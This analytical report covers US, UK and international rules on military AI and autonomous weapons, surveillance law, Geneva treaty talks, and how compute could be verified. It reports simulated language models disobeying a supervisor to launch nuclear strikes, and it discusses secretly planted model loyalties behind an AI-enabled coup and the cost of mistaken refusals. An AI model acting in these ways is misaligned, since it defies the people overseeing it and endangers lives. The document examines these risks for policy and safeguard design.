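The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It permits these weapons, subject to two reviews by senior officials. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development. The system needs a second approval before operational use, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research. The developer must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.

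The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. A person could assess an area and decide to send the weapon there, and it could then operate by itself.

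The directive's standard is vague because the time available for human judgment varies, from seconds for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles to perhaps an hour for a drone over a town. But a standard that varies so much gives an inspector little to measure. If a commander launched thirty drones without looking at any of their targets, the directive would not settle whether the commander had used too little judgment.

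The directive is also narrower than its reputation. It applies to weapon systems, so software that recommends targets to an officer can fall outside it. It also excludes cyber weapons. Some supervised defensive systems, such as those that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles, are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy defense secretary can waive that review for any system in cases of urgent military need.

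Congress has not written the directive into law, but it requires the Pentagon to report on it. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires officials to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act requires an unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department does not have to tell Congress when a waiver runs longer than expected. Legislators can use this information to object or withhold money, but the Pentagon does not need their consent.

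### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, covered AI in the military and the intelligence agencies more broadly. A framework published with it listed uses that were off limits. Agencies could not use AI to:

- track or profile people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress speech or discriminate
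- infer someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- work out someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without warning the reader
- remove people from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons

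Parts of the list restated existing law, and the word "solely" meant an agency could still watch someone if it could name a second reason. Other parts, notably those on emotions, biometrics and casualty estimates, went further than existing law. The framework also required testing, a risk assessment and human oversight for a wider class of "high-impact" uses, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

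The memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework and its list. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) described the old memorandum as outdated and full of "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), an analysis published three days later, called the change a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

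The new memorandum's short list of prohibitions bars the security agencies from building or using AI that suppresses speech, has a built-in ideological slant or carries out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds nothing to the law, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. EPIC also complains that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect constitutional rights.

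The Constitution, federal statutes and the law of armed conflict still apply. Directive 3000.09 also remains in force after the June memorandum, but the White House ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The order does not mention human judgment, so an update could drop the directive's human judgment standard without violating the order.

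In his AI memo of January 2026, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth had already instructed officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". An official who delays a system because of a worrying test result now has to argue against the department's stated priorities.

The June memorandum orders a governance policy that could bring civilian rules into the security agencies. The policy should follow rules such as the budget office's memorandum M-25-21, which requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it and keep it under human oversight. If the policy copied these duties, an intelligence analyst's software would be subject to checks designed for civilian bodies such as a benefits office. But the policy has to follow the civilian rules only "to the extent appropriate", so the agencies can decide how much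 to copy.

### Britain's defence AI rules

Britain also relies on internal rules. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI across defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. Projects with the most serious risks go to senior officials or ministers.

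Britain's JSP 936 is broader than the American Directive 3000.09, because it covers decision-support systems as well as drones. It has a similar central weakness, because British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about as vague as the American one. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. The ministry can also rewrite JSP 936 without a vote in Parliament.

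### What the Senate committee proposed

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets US defence policy. Congress passes it every year, so legislators add measures to it that would struggle to pass alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the fiscal 2027 bill. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) noted that the committee had not tried to regulate them before.

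The rules largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its base text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). That bill appears to be the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 8 June, whose stated purpose includes "maximizing autonomy". The committee similarly wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also adopted Senator Mark Kelly's measure on "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force (Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026)).

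The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists requirements for a system. Operators must be able to supervise it and to intervene or end an attack. The system must have a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control, send its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

A list like this gives testers something to check, which the directive's phrase alone does not. Some items will still be hard to satisfy. An enemy who jams a drone's radio link also blocks the order to stop, so the drone would need to abort the attack on its own when it loses contact. A neural network has no readable chain of reasons for choosing a target, but the drone could save its images, confidence scores and software version so investigators could later rerun the decision.

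Exceptions could weaken the list of requirements. Another Senate bill, in the text published by GovInfo, has very similar requirements but applies them only "to the maximum extent practicable". It requires supervision and a means of stopping an attack only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could then argue that supervision was not appropriate for a drone it had designed to operate without a radio link.

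The committee also wanted the department to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository. Near misses matter because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If a targeting program marked a school bus as a missile launcher and an operator caught the error, other units would want to know. But the repository would depend on units reporting their own mistakes, and the public would probably not see it.

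The clearest rule in the draft prohibits using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of nuclear weapons. It does not cover the steps that lead to that decision, although a president with minutes to respond may have little to go on except what the warning system reports. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban.

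The House took a lighter approach. Basumallik and colleagues report that its draft gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and required it to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate draft was much more detailed but did not address the waivers in Directive 3000.09, so it was unclear whether an official could still waive a review once a statute required it.

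### From the committee to the compromise text

A vote to take up the Senate bill failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's version. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) saw both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy and found the House more favourable to industry.

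The compromise text is dated 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on an alternative testing route for certain weapons programmes, with the same title as in the Senate committee's bill. It also has sections on the deputy directors and annual reports of the Pentagon's testing office, and on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists the committee's rules on human oversight as section 1653 of the original draft. Those rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the act that the president signs.

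### Fewer testers for more weapons

The Senate committee's draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking autonomous weapons. Congress created this office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office approves plans for realistic tests and reports the results to both Congress and the defense secretary. The draft would require the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries".

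In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress decides the budget and could refuse the funding cut.

Testing even one weapon is slow. If a system makes no serious errors in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. Showing that a drone misidentifies fewer than 1 percent of targets therefore takes about 300 trials without a mistake. The result holds only for similar conditions, so testing in five different environments would take about 1,500 trials. A software update can change the error rate, so testers may have to repeat much of the work.

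Simulation can replace some of these trials, and the armed services carry out most tests themselves. The office's main contribution is a second opinion from people whose careers do not depend on the weapon. If a law gave the office more duties while its budget fell by two-thirds, its reviews would probably be less thorough.

Congress has also ordered broader checks on the Pentagon's AI. The fiscal 2026 act requires the department to finish a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and apply it to its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues observe that a very powerful system might have far fewer users. For example, a model that twenty officers used to plan cyberattacks could be exempt from the required assessment.

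| Rule | What it covers | Who can change it | Who hears of breaches or waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous features in weapons | The Pentagon | Congress, for waivers |
| 2024 framework | AI in the security agencies | The president, who withdrew it | Mostly officials |
| June 2026 memorandum | AI in the security agencies | The president | Mostly officials |
| Britain's JSP 936 | All defence AI | The Ministry of Defence | The ministry |
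| Senate committee text | The Pentagon's autonomous weapons and AI | Congress, if it becomes law | The Pentagon, through the incident repository |

### What the law lets agencies watch

Requiring AI surveillance to be "lawful" is a weak limit in the United States, because American law mainly controls how an agency obtains information. It places far fewer limits on how the agency analyses information it already holds, and AI makes that analysis much easier.

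US intelligence agencies have bought Americans' personal data without warrants. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's past location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not believe the ruling applied to location data that it bought. In letters that Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet use without warrants. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it does not stop them from selling the records to data brokers, who can resell them to the government. The Pentagon's intelligence rules count information that anyone can buy as "publicly available".

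In a report that the director of national intelligence declassified in June 2023, the intelligence agencies' own advisers said that commercial data now covers nearly everyone. They said some of it was so sensitive that agencies could once have obtained it only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

Foreign-intelligence collection is the other large source. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets, of whom there were about 270,000 in 2023. When a target writes to an American, the agencies get both sides of the exchange. Officials can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. Most collection outside the United States takes place under Executive Order 12333,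 issued in 1981, and needs no court approval.

Suppose an agency buys phone-location records for a city and uses a model to identify everyone who attended a demonstration. The model finds 50,000 phones, works out where their owners live from their night-time locations, and adds purchased browsing records and public posts. At half an hour per person, human analysts would need 25,000 hours, about a year's work for fourteen people. The amount of work involved used to protect most demonstrators. A model could do it in a day or so, and the agency might never take a step that clearly required a warrant.

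The First Amendment protects demonstrators from government retaliation, but they would have to discover the surveillance before they could sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the challengers could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. The meaning of "lawful" can also change after the fact. In a decision released in January 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that searching section 702 data for an American's communications, which agencies had been doing for years, generally requires a warrant.

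Rules on surveillance can still work when someone outside the agency checks that it follows them. A surveillance court opinion released in 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of section 702 data, including searches for people arrested at protests and for donors to a political campaign. The FBI changed its software so that staff had to choose to include this data, and required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. By the government's count, searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. The court could see the search records, and the FBI needed the court's approval to continue the programme. No comparable court supervises what agencies buy, but the EU's 2020 rulings required independent review of some orders to store or analyse company data.

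Attempts to close these gaps have nearly succeeded. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for much of the data that agencies now buy, but the Senate did not vote on it. The same month, an amendment to require warrants for most searches of section 702 data for information about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

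The Senate committee's June 2026 defence bill would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax. This would be much more restrictive than an "all lawful uses" standard, although the Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. A ban on the Defense Department would cover the NSA but not the FBI or the immigration agencies. An exception for activity that is "otherwise authorised by law" would also still permit any surveillance the law already authorises.

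### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some researchers want to build legal limits into the state's AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, should refuse to break important laws even when the person in charge orders it. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey their user and break the law when it helps. Under their proposal, the law would give AI agents duties but not rights. They think the case for law-following agents is particularly strong in government, because governments have great power and often depend on their own staff to refuse illegal orders.

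American tax law illustrates how AI agents that follow the law could constrain the government using them. It is a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the tax agency to audit a particular person, and a tax official who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. If AI agents replaced these officials, a president's aide could order 500 audits of political opponents. An obedient agent would start the audits, but a law-following agent would refuse and report the request to the inspector general.

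Many orders are not clearly lawful or unlawful. Under military law, soldiers must presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An AI system could follow the same rule and send doubtful cases to a human lawyer. It would then refuse the worst orders but carry out many that a court would later rule unlawful.

Even a small rate of mistaken refusals could make the system unpopular with commanders. Suppose it receives 100,000 orders, of which 10 are illegal. If it wrongly refuses 1 percent of the lawful orders, it will block about 1,000 of them, or about 100 for every illegal order it could stop. An enemy could also try to trigger refusals, for example by painting hospital markings on an ammunition store. These are good reasons to limit automatic refusal to clear crimes and to test it on realistic missions, as Michael suggested for guardrails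 in general.

The harder problem is who decides what the law means. Within the US executive branch, an order President Trump signed in February 2025 makes the president's and attorney general's interpretations of law authoritative. In 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote secret opinions that allowed the CIA to use waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods. The department withdrew the main opinion in 2004. An AI system that deferred to government lawyers would have helped plan the interrogations. A system that interpreted the law itself might have refused, but it might also refuse a lawful order it had misunderstood, and no voter or court would have authorised it to overrule the government.

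A law could reduce this conflict by specifying the forbidden acts. "Do not select a person for investigation because of party membership" needs much less interpretation than "obey the Constitution". Congress could also require the system to follow court rulings over the executive's opinions. This would not help with questions that no court has considered, which are common in secret work.

The June memorandum requires AI systems to comply with applicable laws, which would support a system's refusal to commit a crime. But it also requires them to be "steerable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". Officials could use that ability to remove the refusal.

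### Preventing AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), consider what happens if a government's AI obeys whoever leads the government. People who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, for instance, the KGB's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader whose drones, cyber weapons and administrators were all AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

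In a report published with the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three sources of danger. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. Someone might build in a loyalty that would stay hidden until it was useful. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, which could help them plan a coup that others could not detect or resist. The second danger could involve a company executive or a foreign spy as easily as a president.

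No one has carried out a coup this way, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems and on the history of ordinary coups. Armed forces still need many people to supply, repair and operate their weapons. The danger would grow as AI took over those jobs, and a government would find it easier to set rules before then.

Replacing officers with copies of one AI model could make it less likely that anyone refuses an illegal order. Suppose an illegal operation needs twenty officers, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If twenty copies of a model with the same 10 percent chance replace them, and all the copies decide alike, the chance falls to 10 percent. Real officers influence one another, so the true gap would be smaller. But a model that refused such orders 99 percent of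 the time would be a better safeguard than the officers, so its training and testing matter a great deal.

The Forethought report recommends that military AI refuse to help with coups, and that governments buy it from several developers so that one hidden flaw or loyalty cannot affect every system. It also recommends checks by independent experts for secret loyalties, stronger security to stop insiders from tampering with models, and access to capable AI for legislatures and courts as well as the executive. An opposition senator could then use a model to examine the government's budget or detect unusual orders.

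US policy already favors having several AI suppliers for the Pentagon, so that no company can cut it off. This would also make a hidden loyalty in one supplier's models less dangerous. But it offers less protection against the president or defense secretary if every supplier has agreed to the same clause and changes its models at the same official's request.

### Checking what the executive controls

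Both proposals require someone to verify how a secret system behaves. An auditor could test how a model responds to illegal orders before deployment, then record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later compare this hash with that of the model in use to check whether an agency had swapped or retrained it, without seeing details of the agency's missions. Officials could still change the instructions, data or tools the model uses without altering the model itself, so the audit would have to cover those too.

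The auditor would also need protection from the people it audits. In early 2025 the Trump administration removed several officials who had some role in deciding whether the executive was following the law. In January Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Also in January, Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, and left it without a quorum. In February Hegseth replaced the top military lawyers of the army and air force, saying he wanted lawyers who would not be "roadblocks".

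A congressional office, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would be harder for a president to control. Congress could give a small team with security clearances the right to inspect AI systems, test them with illegal orders and report to the intelligence and defence committees. It could also refuse to fund any system the team had not examined. The power to withhold funding may matter more than the right to inspect, since the weapons-plant safety board also had legal rights of access and the Energy Department still denied its requests.

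Control through funding is slow, however, and a president could attempt a coup before the next budget. The useful safeguards would then be those already in the system, such as a trained refusal that takes weeks to remove or a requirement that two agencies approve any change to the model. A determined executive could eventually defeat both, but would need engineers to retrain the model and officials to approve the change, and in that time one of them might refuse or tell Congress.

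## Whether states can agree on limits and check them

A treaty is harder to undo than a government's own rules, because other governments have a stake in it and may respond to a breach. But the long-running talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have not produced any binding limits. The United States and China have made a few short statements about human control, and international summits have produced voluntary principles. None of these efforts has settled how one government would check what another's armed forces do with AI. Researchers have made the most progress on checking the training of very large models, which takes so many chips and so much electricity that a state would struggle to hide it.

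### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is only a framework, as Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each on one type of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but a government may still want to block one it could decline to join, because a treaty can put pressure on outsiders through their allies, suppliers and voters.

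From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts worked under a cautious mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without prejudging its legal nature (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

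In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested in a draft that negotiations toward a protocol take fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Jurist reported that by the middle of the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

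Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so diplomats continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Russia and the United States did most of the visible blocking, but several American allies had reason to be content with the result.

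### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over its last two days. Løvold works at Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the account of the drafts is specific enough to be useful whatever one thinks of the outcome.

By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another disputed sentence suggested that the text would mostly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

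On Friday afternoon the closed meeting considered a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight, supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions. They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then gave up the presumption. Under the text at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were still to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

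The verb in the mandate probably matters less than the type of document specified. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty five years later. The Geneva mandate specifies only an "instrument", which could turn out to be a protocol, a code of conduct or a mixture of the two. The experts will draft it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend a legal form at the end. Since the parties will again decide by consensus, a government could spend two years softening the text and then refuse to make it binding.

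The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, defended the compromise, and the Swiss foreign ministry called it "a significant step forward" in a release reposted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. This view has some merit, because the experts were previously asked to list elements of an instrument and are now asked to write one. Thöni was also right that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. According to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

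The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. After the conference, it regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). It objects partly to the delay. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. If she is right, a treaty drafted over two years could have to cover many more weapons and owners. The Red Cross also has a moral objection, which better software would not resolve. Its legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a line.

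### A treaty without the main military powers

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, where no single government has a veto. They could ask for a mandate from the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, or a willing government could invite others to a separate conference. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, so a majority supports some kind of action, but it is less certain that a majority would support leaving the Geneva process. Stop Killer Robots complained that the General Assembly's 2025 resolution had not even mandated further informal consultations, partly because its sponsors wanted to support the experts' work in Geneva.

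Landmines are the usual precedent. After the parties to the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada hosted a separate process that produced a ban the following year. Members have since destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced they would leave, citing the threat from Russia.

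A treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same weakness, probably in a worse form. Its members would give up an advantage that their most dangerous neighbours had kept, and the states building the most advanced systems would have no duties under it and face no inspections. A country that depends on American weapons might hesitate to sign if joint operations would put its soldiers in breach.

The treaty would still have some effect on countries that don't join. If Germany joined, for example, the treaty could stop German companies from selling sensors for banned weapons to anyone, and banks in member countries might stop lending to manufacturers. Without Russia or the United States, drafters could also write a much clearer prohibition, perhaps on weapons that select people as targets. Supporters have to choose between strict rules that bind the more willing states and loose rules that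 might bind everyone. After November, they can't be sure that the Geneva talks will produce even loose binding rules, so the drawbacks of a separate treaty seem smaller than before.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

On 16 November 2024, after a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is one sentence in each government's official summary, not a treaty, and it has no definitions or means of checking compliance. Like the nuclear rule in the Senate committee's defence bill, it covers only the final decision. But both governments put the same commitment in writing, which has been rare in this field.

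Experiments with language models give one reason for the commitment. Fujimoto and Benz describe a study that placed five commercial models in simulated international crises as national decision-makers. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In later simulations with twelve newer models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. No government is known to have given such a model control of nuclear weapons, and models may behave more strangely in a simulation with no real casualties than they would in a command post. The results are still a fair argument for keeping a person in charge, and the two governments could accept that argument without trusting each other.

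The 2026 talks between Presidents Trump and Xi are harder to interpret, because much of the record consists of what officials said afterwards. After a meeting in September, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

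US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. If Bessent's account is accurate, the commitment is far broader than the one from Lima, since it would cover ordinary targeting as well as nuclear weapons. But an official can't hold another government to a commitment it never published. The wording is also loose, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it could count as "involved".

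The incident channel may prove more useful than the broad promises. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that formal AI arms control may be premature while governments are still working out their own policies. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact rather than fixed limits. If an American naval drone malfunctioned and headed towards a Chinese ship, a quick message that the drone was faulty could prevent the Chinese side from firing in response, provided they believed it. Both sides can accept such a channel because it doesn't limit their weapons.

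### The summits on responsible military AI

Separate summits on the responsible military use of AI began in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more concrete "blueprint".

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration. They included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined to sign. The declaration set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. It asked signatories to share information about their oversight where national security allowed.

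Fewer states signed as the text became more specific, although the change of government in Washington also explains part of the fall. Britain and South Korea signed these voluntary principles but, according to the EU diplomats, resisted binding rules in Geneva nine months later. The two governments may accept testing and human responsibility as good practice but not want a foreign court or conference to judge how they apply them. The principles can still help a defence ministry that wants to improve its procedures, much as a shared technical standard does. But they provide no inspectors, and a country that ignores them loses little.

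### How much a large training run needs

A limit on training is easier to express in numbers than a limit on autonomy. For example, states might agree that nobody, including armed forces, could use more than 10^27 computing operations to train a model without inspectors' approval. That limit is ten times the threshold in California's law.

A developer with 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach this limit of 10^27 operations. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, but delivers 40 percent of that in practice because it spends time waiting for data. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15, or 4 × 10^19, operations a second, so 10^27 operations take 25 million seconds. At 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws about 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000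 average American homes.

Newer chips lower these figures. Each Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the same numerical precision and needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling. The table assumes throughout that chips run at 40 percent of peak speed.

| | 100,000 H100 chips | 100,000 Blackwell chips | 40,000 Blackwell chips |
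|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10^27 operations | 290 days | 116 days | 290 days |
| Power | 140 megawatts | 200 megawatts | 80 megawatts |
| Electricity used | 970 gigawatt-hours | 560 gigawatt-hours | 560 gigawatt-hours |

A patient government could therefore do the same training with 40 percent of the chips and little more than half the power. Less precise arithmetic, which some developers already use, could roughly halve the number of chips again. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. An agreement that never lowered its limit on operations would gradually permit more dangerous models. Inspectors who searched only for sites above 140 megawatts would soon miss some training runs.

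### Following the chips

Chips are a natural place to start checking because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory they need. Inspectors could give each chip an identity at the factory, record every sale, and visit data centres to check that the chips were where their owners claimed. A defence ministry would then have to explain a large purchase even if it kept the chips on a military base.

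The register would have to be very nearly complete. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world had computing capacity equal to more than 15 million H100 chips. If the register missed 1 percent of that, the missing chips would be more than enough for the 290-day run. The register would also miss chips that a country made for itself, unless inspectors had access to that country's factories.

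Current smuggling gives an idea of how many chips can go missing. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of the trade. The middle estimate exceeds the 100,000 chips in the example, even though the US government was trying to stop the smuggling at the time.

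### Power and satellite images

A site that draws 140 megawatts needs a large electrical connection or its own power station, and it must release nearly all that energy as heat. Satellites can photograph the substations, generators and rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI already uses such images, along with building permits, to estimate the capacity of commercial data centres. Fujimoto and Benz note that states routinely use satellites and electronic surveillance to check arms agreements. The method needs no permission from the government under suspicion, so it could work for military sites too.

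Satellite images show what a building is more reliably than what it is used for. From above, a data centre that trains a model looks much like one that answers customers' questions. Power use alone doesn't identify a data centre either, since an aluminium smelter can also use hundreds of megawatts, though its buildings look different. To hide training, a government might bury the cooling equipment or divide the work among fourteen sites of 10 megawatts each. Dividing the work would slow it because the sites must keep exchanging data, but developers have been getting better at training across several sites.

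It would be simpler to hide the run in a commercial data centre. The largest now draw far more than 140 megawatts, so a company could give a classified project a fraction of its chips without changing anything visible from space. Inspectors would have to enter the data centre to detect this.

### Inspectors, devices and informants

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers agreements that cover state-run projects as well as companies. Scher and Thiergart conclude that many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but that physical access can often substitute for them. For example, an inspector who can enter a data centre, count the chips and read the power meters does not need a tamper-proof device inside each chip.

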